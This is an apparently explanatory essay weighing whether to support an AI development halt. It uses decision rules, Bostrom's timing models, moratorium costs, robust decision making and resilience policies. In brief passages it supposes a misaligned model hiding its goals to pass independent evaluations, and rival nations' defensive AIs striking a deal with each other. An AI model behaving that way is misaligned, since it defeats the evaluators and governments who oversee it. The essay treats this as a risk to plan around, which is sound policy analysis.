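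Other rules do give an answer, but they disagree. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a worst-case rule in 1989, under which a person picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Both plans do worst at 50%, where switching gives 52.5% and staying gives 47.5%, so under this rule the director should switch. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. Her largest possible regret is 5 points if she stays (at the top of the range) and 6.1 points if she switches (at the bottom), so by this rule she should stay. Neither rule is obviously wrong, so a person who uses only one may be deciding the answer by choosing the rule.

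Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) proposes that the stakes should determine how wide a range to use. In Hill's account, people hold a series of nested ranges and are more confident that the truth lies in the wider ones. Richard Bradley defends a similar view in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Someone who is fairly sure that a mushroom is edible might say so in a quiz, but should want to be much surer before eating it. For a small decision, the director could act on her best guess of 26%. For one that could affect human survival, she should use a range that she is very confident contains the right answer, perhaps 5% to 80%.

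At first this seems to favour caution about AI. Hill combines his proposal with the worst-case rule. Both plans do worse as p rises, so the rule always uses the top of the range, and higher stakes raise that top. When p is 80%, switching gives a 36% chance of a good outcome and staying gives 22%. The director would therefore stay if the stakes were low and switch if they were high.

But she also has to be confident about what the switch would achieve, and so far the calculation has treated its 25% chance in the pessimists' world as known. The evidence about governments does not support that much precision. If the true figure could be anything from 3.9% to 25%, the worst case for switching at a credence of 80% is

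0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 80 ≈ 19,

which is below the 22% from staying. The director should now keep to the mainline plan, even though her opinion of the pessimists has not changed. These figures are illustrative too, but the reversal is not a peculiarity of them. Higher stakes call for more confidence in every belief that a decision relies on, and leaving the plan relies on one about politics that staying does not.

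A company deciding whether to train a potentially dangerous new model relies on the belief that the model will be safe, so Hill's and Bradley's proposal supports caution about training it. The foundation, by contrast, is deciding whether to take its money away from safety work that might help, so the same proposal supports caution about doing that. It is consistent to ask developers for strong evidence before they build and campaigners for strong evidence before they abandon everything else. The proposal is less help when neither can supply it, because someone must then decide what happens by default. Development continues if the default is whatever people are already doing, and stops if the default is the world without the new system. Decision theory doesn't settle which default is right, and much of the dispute between MIRI and the developers is about that question.

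## Estimating what a switch costs if the pessimists are wrong

In the director's table, switching lowers the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 80% if the pessimists are wrong. This 10-point loss, C in the break-even formula, is an invented figure. To estimate it properly, she has to ask what a halt, or even a failed campaign for one, would damage if the mainline plan would have worked.

She also has to ask how long the damage would last. Damage is recoverable if people can repair it within some years and still reach the outcome they would otherwise have had. It is permanent if they can't, because people have died or the world has settled into an arrangement nobody can undo.

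### Lives lost while people wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, has made the most detailed case that delay does serious harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so that most of them would live far longer.

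His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

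People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying at the present rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has dropped to

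x* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

When the risk is above x*, another year of research saves more lives than are lost during that year of waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), x* is about 19%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should then wait eight months, someone who starts with 50% should wait a little over nine years, and someone who starts with 5% should launch immediately. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, x* is 69%, so under the model it is better to launch at once even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

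Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. If they value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the distant centuries matter less, and the wait grows from nine years to 11. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to under seven years. The waits become somewhat longer again if people would rather keep the life they have than gamble it on a much longer one. Very long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress.

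The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can examine it and use its abilities. He supposes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes the best plan even includes speeding up the first stage.

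This advice counts against halting too early, but it depends on someone being able to pause at the end, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals. It also depends on the system being safe to study, which the pessimists dispute. The first stage may also be nearly over. An AI that already leads a quarter of its developer's model research is much closer to the system Bostrom has in mind than anything that existed in 2022, so a pause soon could fall in the period when he thinks pauses are most useful.

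The model also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. If people died at a constant rate and lived 40 more years on average, 2.5% of them, about 200 million, would die in the first year. The actual rate is lower because most people alive are fairly young. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. With that rate in the formula and risk falling by 10% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk reaches about 6%, rather than the 19% that the 2.5% rate gives. The correction matters less for long delays, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

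### Whose future counts

Bostrom considers only people who are alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this choice produces most of the conclusion. He accuses Bostrom of giving readers a case for speed while keeping the option to deny it by saying he only worked out what one perspective implies. Häggström also points out that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life.

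Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord similarly argues that superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

Bostrom answered objections like these in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine the parts one at a time. Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, and Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options. He accepted that people's concern for their children favours waiting,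 but added that they also care about their parents, which favours speed. Another commenter noted that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable.

These are fair answers from someone exploring one moral view, but they don't make the numbers a guide to policy, and the paper says it doesn't imply any particular policy. One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to help future generations exist, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch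 would be about 6% instead of 19%.

A model that gives future generations full weight can favor a much longer wait. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) treats the danger of waiting as the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. With the same 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait is about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In a model like this, slower safety progress or greater danger from other sources raises the risk worth accepting at launch.

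The director can use these models to estimate one part of C. Suppose a halt delays transformative AI by ten years, about as long as the slowdown Kokotajlo proposed to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Without the delay, the chance of a good outcome is 90%, as in her table. The next table shows how many percentage points the delay would add or subtract. For people now alive, the figures measure the chance that a person survives to see the good outcome. All these numbers are illustrative, as is the 0.1% yearly risk of other disasters.

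| Whose future counts | Risk of failure falls by 10% a year | No safety progress during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| All generations | Gain of 6 | Loss of 1 |
| People now alive, at about today's death rate | Loss of 1 | Loss of 7 |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's constant death rate | Loss of 15 | Loss of 20 |

In the top left corner, a ten-year delay improves the outcome even though the pessimists are wrong, because the mainline plan still has a 10% chance of failing and the extra time reduces that chance. C can therefore be negative for someone who cares equally about all generations and expects researchers to use the time well. Whether they could do so depends on how the halt is designed, since a ban like MIRI's on AI research could also slow alignment work.

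The harm from a switch also depends on what AI can do without becoming superintelligent. Several critics in the discussion argued that more specialised AI could produce many of the same treatments, so the choice is not just between superintelligence and today's medicine. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would make a longer delay best for people now alive, but said this progress has been slow. A halt that let medical AI continue would lead to fewer deaths than one that stopped it.

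The income lost to a short delay looks modest. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path several months late. Growth in computing power reduces the cost of the delay. If computing power quadruples in a year, research that would have taken half of the developer's computing power takes only an eighth a year later, and the developer can use much of the rest for safety.

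Gan takes the risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, which in one example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. If safety research is only just productive enough for the developer to keep its promises on both risk and delay, the policy reduces that chance to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the project's judgments imply, the cheapest version of the policy lasts 7.5 months and costs customers 4.1% of the five-year value. If there was no danger, customers would bear these losses for nothing, but an economy can recover from them. The figures are little guide to the losses from a halt lasting decades, in which computing power might not grow at all.

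### Rivals who do not slow down

A slowdown that covers only some developers can let less careful ones catch up. Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* attributes two versions of this worry to Scott Alexander. The first is that efforts to slow AI would mostly affect the United States, so other countries would take the lead. The second is that public criticism would mostly discourage the companies that care about safety.

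*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a laggard, each choosing whether to race or pause, where safety work holds back capability. The laggard races if it sees a chance to overtake a careful leader and thinks that losing control of AI would not be very harmful. If both countries think the harm would be great enough, each does better to pause as long as the other does too. A one-sided slowdown is therefore most likely to backfire where the other side doubts the danger, and there will probably be more doubters if the pessimists are wrong and nothing frightening happens.

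Being overtaken also matters most if the pessimists are wrong. If nobody can align advanced AI, a careful developer fails along with a careless one, and it makes little difference which arrives first. If alignment is only moderately hard, care could decide the outcome. Suppose a careful leader would succeed 90% of the time and its rival 70%. A slowdown that made the rival 25 percentage points more likely to finish first would then lower the chance of success by 5 percentage points, half the director's estimate of C.

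The length of the slowdown limits the loss if the pessimists are wrong. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, partly because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A campaign asking one country to stop for several years would not have this safeguard.

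### How a moratorium might end

A worldwide moratorium avoids that problem but creates another if it lets many developers work up to the same limit. Toby Ord warned in a July interview (Wiblin 2026) that many actors could end up just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium lifts. Before the moratorium, a developer with a lead of a few months could use that time for safety. Afterwards, nobody may have a lead, and chips built in the meantime could make the race faster, as Davidson calculated for Plan A.

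Ord still favours a moratorium, and prefers it to a pause because a pause implies that development will restart automatically, whereas under a moratorium society would have to find a compelling reason to lift the ban. He thinks a ban might discourage speculative investment and become normal and easier to maintain over time. If a build-up of chips is the problem, governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. His example of a lasting norm is the one against human genetic engineering. In the early 20th century many intellectuals expected people to improve the human stock as soon as they knew how, but societies came to see doing so as wrong.

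The example shows that a prohibition can last without inspectors in every laboratory. It also suggests that a prohibition can remain in place even after a careful assessment of the technology, which matters if the pessimists are wrong. An open-ended moratorium gives companies no end date to prepare for, which reduces the danger of a race but also makes a permanent ban more likely.

Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen. Leaders might put off a frightening decision each time it came up. Or the people in charge might always be of an age and state of health that made waiting a few more decades better for them personally. He thinks the danger is greater if a moratorium grows out of mass hostility to AI, and greater still if it applies everywhere, because development could not continue in any country. MIRI's design would work only if it applied everywhere.

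Nobody has measured how likely a permanent ban is. The estimate should be fairly low, because competition between countries makes a ban hard to sustain and arms-control treaties have mostly ended too soon rather than lasted too long. But a permanent ban would destroy so much of the value of a successful mainline plan that even a low probability adds noticeably to C.

### Concentrated power and weaker defences

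To enforce a halt, governments would need powers such as the monitoring of chips and researchers that MIRI proposes. Most people might accept this if AI could destroy humanity. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, like electricity, governments would have gained intrusive powers over general-purpose computing for little benefit. Bostrom warns that a control system strong enough to enforce a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction, and that an exemption for national security would move AI into less open military programmes. An international ban without such exemptions would avoid that shift.

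Restrictions also delay the people who defend against misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models whether developers should release open-weight AI, which anyone can download and run. In the model, while a system is withheld from attackers, defenders might get early access through a selected release, find a substitute later, or have nothing until everyone gets the system. The harm from withholding therefore depends on whether defenders get it first. A halt to frontier development would similarly deny hospitals, banks and software companies defensive tools that only better AI could provide. It would also leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

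The mainline plan also concentrates power, so only the additional concentration that a halt would cause should count against a halt. If alignment works, a few companies or governments could control systems far more capable than anyone else's, and several critics of Bostrom's paper feared that those in control would use them to dominate everyone permanently. A secretive national programme to enforce a halt could add a lot of concentration, while an agreement with shared inspections and published rules could add little or even reduce it. Society could mostly recover from weaker defences once the restrictions ended, apart from the harm done in the meantime, but it might not recover from a government that used AI controls to escape removal from office.

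### Access and goodwill at the companies

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly "fossil fuel community" that went to the same parties. AI safety researchers in 2022 similarly knew the people building the systems, worked beside them and sometimes changed sides. One argument against trying to slow AI was that it would end this alliance, and safety researchers would lose their jobs, their access to models and their influence over how companies used them.

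Grace questioned the moral language in this argument. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she wrote that the companies' possible reaction should be called "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". She argued that asking someone to be careful is cooperative, and that describing it as betrayal could make hostility more likely. Even if she is right that safety researchers would be doing nothing wrong, they could still lose access.

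Events since 2022 suggest that the field as a whole has lost little. Despite MIRI's campaign for a worldwide halt, the companies kept employing alignment researchers, and Amodei has proposed more access for outside evaluators. Alexander went on to help write Plan A. The companies' relations with the campaigners are worse. Häggström notes that in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accused "doomers" of sensationalism and of language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. This record is consistent with companies tolerating calls for a slowdown but not inviting the people who want to close them down to inspect their models.

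It also doesn't show what would happen if most safety researchers switched at once. The companies might then treat safety work as a political threat, close ranks and push worried experts aside, as Bostrom fears. He accepts that calls for a pause might instead increase funding for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative.

People who leave can also lose the knowledge that comes from working with others. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private, partly because it feared that publishing might speed up AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* criticises this kind of caution and quotes a researcher who later thought "we were overly cautious". If the pessimists are wrong, alignment research is what makes the mainline plan succeed, so each year of withheld results or missing access is a real loss. The loss is mostly recoverable, because companies can rehire people and researchers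 can publish old results, unless the most important work is already over by then.

### Credibility after a failed warning

If nobody heeds campaigners' calls for a halt and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing the campaigners. Bostrom lists this among the ways a campaign could backfire. He adds that pausing too early could do similar damage, because people who thought the pause had been pointless would be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

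There is very little evidence on how much harm a switch does if the pessimists are wrong. The best-known case so far is from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The companies carried on and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 the heads of three leading developers were calling for slower progress. Other events may have changed their minds, but the failed request at least didn't make the idea unacceptable.

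The damage should depend on what the campaigners predicted. Imagine a listener who thinks it equally likely that they are good judges of the danger or that the true chance of catastrophe is 5%. The campaigners say 95%, and no catastrophe occurs. The listener should now trust them with a probability of

0.5 × 0.05/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%.

If they had said 26%, the listener's trust would have fallen only from 50% to 44%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the director can support a halt at less risk to her credibility than someone who claims to be nearly certain. She would have to say publicly that she thinks the danger is probably not real, which is honest but less effective as a slogan.

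If the pessimists are wrong about the danger, lost credibility mostly harms the campaigners, who can rebuild it by forecasting better. Losing credibility could do more damage if the pessimists are right about the danger but expect it too soon. The public would then ignore a second, correct warning, and there would be no time to regain its trust.

### What permanent costs do to the threshold

Most of these costs would arise even if the pessimists were right. The table sorts them by whether people could recover from them and by what would happen if the pessimists were right.

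| Cost of switching | Can people recover? | If the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | From lost income, but not from deaths | Much smaller, since few of the benefits would have arrived |
| A less careful developer takes the lead | Only if the lead can change again in time | Small, since care would not have been enough |
| A race when a moratorium ends | Not if it causes a catastrophe | Small, since a race was already likely to end badly |
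| A moratorium that never ends | No | Also arises, but may be better than the alternative |
| Concentrated state power | Often not | Also arises |
| Weaker defences against misuse | Mostly | Also arises |
| Lost access and goodwill | Mostly | Also arises, though the lost work was less likely to succeed |
| Lost credibility | Mostly | Arises if the warning comes too early, and may be permanent |

The last column matters because a loss that occurs whether or not the pessimists are right increases C and also reduces B, the benefit of switching if they are right. With the director's illustrative values of 20 for B and 10 for C, the break-even credence is 33%. A further loss of 8 points that occurs only if the pessimists are wrong raises it to 18/38, or 47%. If the same loss occurs either way, it rises to 18/30, or 60%.

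A moratorium that never ends is an example of a permanent cost. Suppose the director had assumed that any halt would end once development was safe, but now gives switching a 10% chance, also an illustrative figure, of leading to a permanent ban. If she counts a world without advanced AI as a complete loss, switching gives 72 points instead of 80 when the pessimists are wrong, and 22.5 instead of 25 when they are right. C becomes 18, B becomes 17.5, and the break-even credence rises to 51%. A recoverable cost of one point when the pessimists are wrong would have raised it only to 35%.

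But she may not see such a world as a complete loss. If it is half as good as a successful future with AI, a permanent ban is worth 50 points. Switching is then worth 77 points if the pessimists are wrong and 27.5 if they are right, so C is 13, B is 22.5, and the break-even credence is 37%. If the pessimists are right, the possibility of a permanent ban now makes switching more attractive, because a ban is worth 50 points and a 25% chance of a successful future is worth only 25.

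In Bostrom's simplest model, 40 years of life without superintelligence are worth about 3% of the 1,400 years with it, so a permanent ban is almost a complete loss. Häggström has in mind people who would refuse a small risk of death for a 1,000-year life, and they would rate a world without superintelligence far higher. The director should stay with the mainline plan on either view if she uses her best guess of 26%. At 50%, the top of her range, she should just barely stay if a permanent ban is a complete loss, and switch if it is half as good as success.

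## Looking for actions that do well whichever camp is right

In most versions of the illustrative example, the director should stay with the mainline plan at the low end of her range and switch at the high end. She can keep refining her estimates or look for a robust action, meaning one that does acceptably well whichever camp is right. A robust action can be a whole plan or a single measure, such as having outsiders test new AI models.

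### Testing plans against many futures

Most planners start with a forecast and choose the best plan for it, which can go badly wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the UK's risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

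Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed an alternative called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward, from plans to futures. It has four steps:

1. The people who have to decide list their goals, the plans open to them and the things they are unsure about.
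2. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. They repair the plan or compare it with others, and repeat the test until the people deciding accept the remaining trade-offs.

In 2007 a RAND team used the method to test a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which did not account for climate change. The team counted the plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures. It usually failed only when three things happened together: rain and snow declined by at least 10%, a smaller share of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency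 expected.

The team then tried a version in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too wide. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change could support this plan, because they only had to agree that it was worth its cost.

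The method is harder to apply to AI. Hydrologists have tested their models of rainfall and aquifers against long records, but nobody has a comparable model of how very capable AI systems or frightened governments would behave. If a plan fails in 25 of 200 futures, that also doesn't mean it has a 12.5% chance of failing, because the analysts choose which futures to include. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them. An analyst who includes few futures in which the pessimists are right will conclude that the mainline plan is robust.

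Counting failures also gives a budget overrun the same weight as human extinction. The director should therefore ask how much each plan loses in each world, as well as how often it fails.

### The hedged plan in numbers

The director can use the method on a small scale, with only two futures. The mainline plan does badly in the pessimists' world, and the hedged plan is meant to fix that. Under it, the foundation would keep funding safety work but spend part of its budget on building the means for a later halt.

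Suppose the hedged plan gives an 18% chance of a good outcome if the pessimists are right and 87% if they are wrong. These numbers are illustrative, like those for staying and switching. A plan's regret in each world is how far it falls short of the best plan for that world.

| Plan | Good outcome if the pessimists are right | Good outcome if they are wrong | Regret if they are right | Regret if they are wrong | Worst regret |
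|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5% | 90% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Switch | 25% | 80% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge | 18% | 87% | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose worst regret is smallest, which here is the hedged plan. That plan does nearly as well as the best one whichever camp is right, though someone who knew which camp was right would choose a different plan.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities. This helps when people can't agree on them, but the rule would still select the hedged plan if the pessimists had one chance in a thousand of being right. The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a drastic plan that gives a 40% chance of a good outcome if the pessimists are right and 10% if they are wrong (these numbers are also invented). The director would reject this plan at any credence in her range. But listing it raises the best available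 chance of a good outcome in the pessimists' world from 25% to 40%. The worst regret becomes 22 percentage points for hedging and 15 for switching, so the rule now selects switching. She should not change her mind because of an option she would never take, so she needs to check the result against expected value.

Let p again be her credence that the pessimists are right. Hedging beats staying when

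13p > 3(1 − p),

which is true above 3/16, or about 19%. It beats switching when

7(1 − p) > 7p,

which is true below 50%. The hedged plan therefore has the highest expected value when her credence is between about 19% and 50%. At her best guess of 26%, it gives a good outcome 69.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for staying and 65.7% for switching. At 13%, the bottom of her range, it is only 0.9 points behind staying, and at 50% it ties with switching.

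This result depends on the 18%, which assumes that the means to halt development will usually work. They might fail because inspectors can't find hidden chips, a rival refuses to stop, or no leader will give the order. Suppose the hedged plan then gives only a 7% chance of a good outcome in the pessimists' world, and still lowers that chance by three points in the other. It now beats staying only if credence in the pessimists' view is above 60%, and beats switching only if it is below 28%, so it is never the best plan. Its worst regret rises to 18 points, and switching is the minimax regret choice.

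If the director is unsure whether the means to halt would work, she can average the two cases, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. With these illustrative numbers and a credence of 26%, hedging beats staying only if she gives the means at least about a 60% chance of working.

Robust decision making helps find assumptions like this one. Lempert and colleagues describe a 2007 debate over renewing a US law that backed terrorism insurance with federal money. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. A RAND team varied 17 assumptions and found that almost any other level of compensation reversed the conclusion. The director's decision depends in the same way on the assumption that a halt would work, so she learns more by investigating it than by working out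 whether her credence is 26% or 30%.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy, have made the best-known case for robust measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. But they don't want policy to depend on this forecast, and think governments should prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false.

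They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that a society can limit the damage and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and describe the first three as "no regret" policies:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the expertise, research and transparency that good policy requires
- direct protections, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI
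- spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, for example through open models that anyone can download

They admit that the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still pursue that group cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. Governments could fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report how people use their systems and how the systems fail, and tell researchers what evidence would affect policy. They also recommend joint projects between researchers who disagree. Judging by the one Rosenberg and colleagues described, such projects may be better at identifying useful evidence than at producing agreement.

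Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. If everyone relied on a few permitted models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power if AI is an ordinary technology. Open models would spread that power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the camps would work.

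In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will affect the economy slowly, but not their view of its dangers. He argued that AI acquires abilities its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that government action is more extraordinary the more it relies on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think action with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

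Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons as their main example of how much effort restrictions take. Controlling these weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspection, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The authors see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and think restrictions would gain a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones. They would rather strengthen defences. For years, anyone has been able to use programs that find security flaws faster than a person could, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The authors acknowledge that the change was painful at first and expect the same with AI.

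Their argument is well supported for models that already exist, since people can copy those. Training a more capable model is different, because it is limited by the chip bottleneck that MIRI's proposed agreement and Plan A both rely on. The exchange was also about people misusing AI, while the pessimists are mainly worried about AI that nobody has managed to align.

The AI Futures Project, which later published Plan A, had already raised that problem in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members argue that better defences don't help if the defenders' AI is also misaligned. They imagine the United States and China each relying on AI for protection against the other, until the two systems make a deal with each other. They also doubt that spreading a technology widely makes a society better at responding to shocks. They point out that a government trying to cut off money to terrorists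 after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions. The AI Futures Project replies that the fastest adopters matter more, above all AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research supports the AI Futures Project on this point. It suggests that there may be less time to build resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though it doesn't show that resilience is a bad policy.

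Despite this, the AI Futures Project regards the pair as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". In November 2025, people from both groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and his co-authors found that their near-term policy priorities overlapped substantially, and agreed that AI would mostly remain a normal, tool-like technology until strong AGI appeared. Their agreement therefore mostly covers the period before their forecasts diverge.

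### Candidate measures in both worlds

**Independent evaluation.** Outside experts can test AI models and check what companies say about them. Even if the pessimists are wrong, the experts will find ordinary faults and give regulators evidence that does not come from the seller. If the pessimists are right, their tests might produce the evidence that persuades a government to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to evaluate AI among investments worth making regardless of when AGI arrives, along with technical expertise in government, systems for tracking AI progress, and forums for international coordination. This RAND report, published in April, was drafted mainly by language models under human direction. It calls for evaluators outside the leading companies to keep writing new tests, because leading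 benchmarks often stop being informative within two years.

Evaluation could do harm if the pessimists are right, though. A model that hides its goals might pass, and approval from an independent body would make people more willing to use it. Evaluators could guard against this by examining how a developer trains and monitors its models as well as how the models behave, and by saying clearly what their tests can't rule out.

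Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, as does the AI Futures Project. If AI is an ordinary technology, these rules help people find faulty products and hold companies responsible for them. If the pessimists are right, the same rules could reveal how far AI has automated its own development, or allow an employee to warn the public about a dangerous model. The main cost is compliance. Sarma and colleagues warn that poorly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, so it would make sense to apply the strictest rules only to the most advanced developers.

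Information helps only if someone acts on it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file their plans for particular crises. People who disagree about how likely a crisis is can still say what they would do in one. Few companies would volunteer such plans, because everyone would benefit but the company would give up some freedom to decide later. Governments have been slow too. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete US federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, though both camps wanted it.

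**Verification technology** makes it possible to check whether a company or country is keeping a promise, for example by inspecting data centres or monitoring chips. If the pessimists are right, an international halt is unlikely to last without it, and if they are wrong, governments can still use it to enforce ordinary safety commitments. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers have set quite different danger thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

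Whether verification does well whichever camp is right depends on its design. Checking only the largest training runs would intrude on just a few companies, but it could stop working within a few years as algorithms improve, which matters most if the pessimists are right. Tracking every advanced chip and AI researcher would bring the intrusive powers that make a halt harmful if the pessimists are wrong.

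**Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.** Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses find security flaws before attackers do. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures help even if attackers don't use AI.

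If the pessimists are right, the value of defences such as better network security depends on how capable the misaligned system is. Better security could hinder systems like the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 cyberattacks, but it would probably do little against a superintelligence, which could look for any remaining weakness. The defences are still worth having, but a pessimist should not count on them to prevent the outcome they fear most.

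All these measures take time and money. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right and AI reaches human level between 2026 and 2029, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready. This favours measures that existing organisations can carry out quickly. Sarma and colleagues also warn against using the size of the possible catastrophe to justify every precaution, since that argument could support almost any spending.

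Even research funding is in dispute, because each camp can support more research and still want to spend the money quite differently. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on the risks that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

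### What broad agreement can leave out

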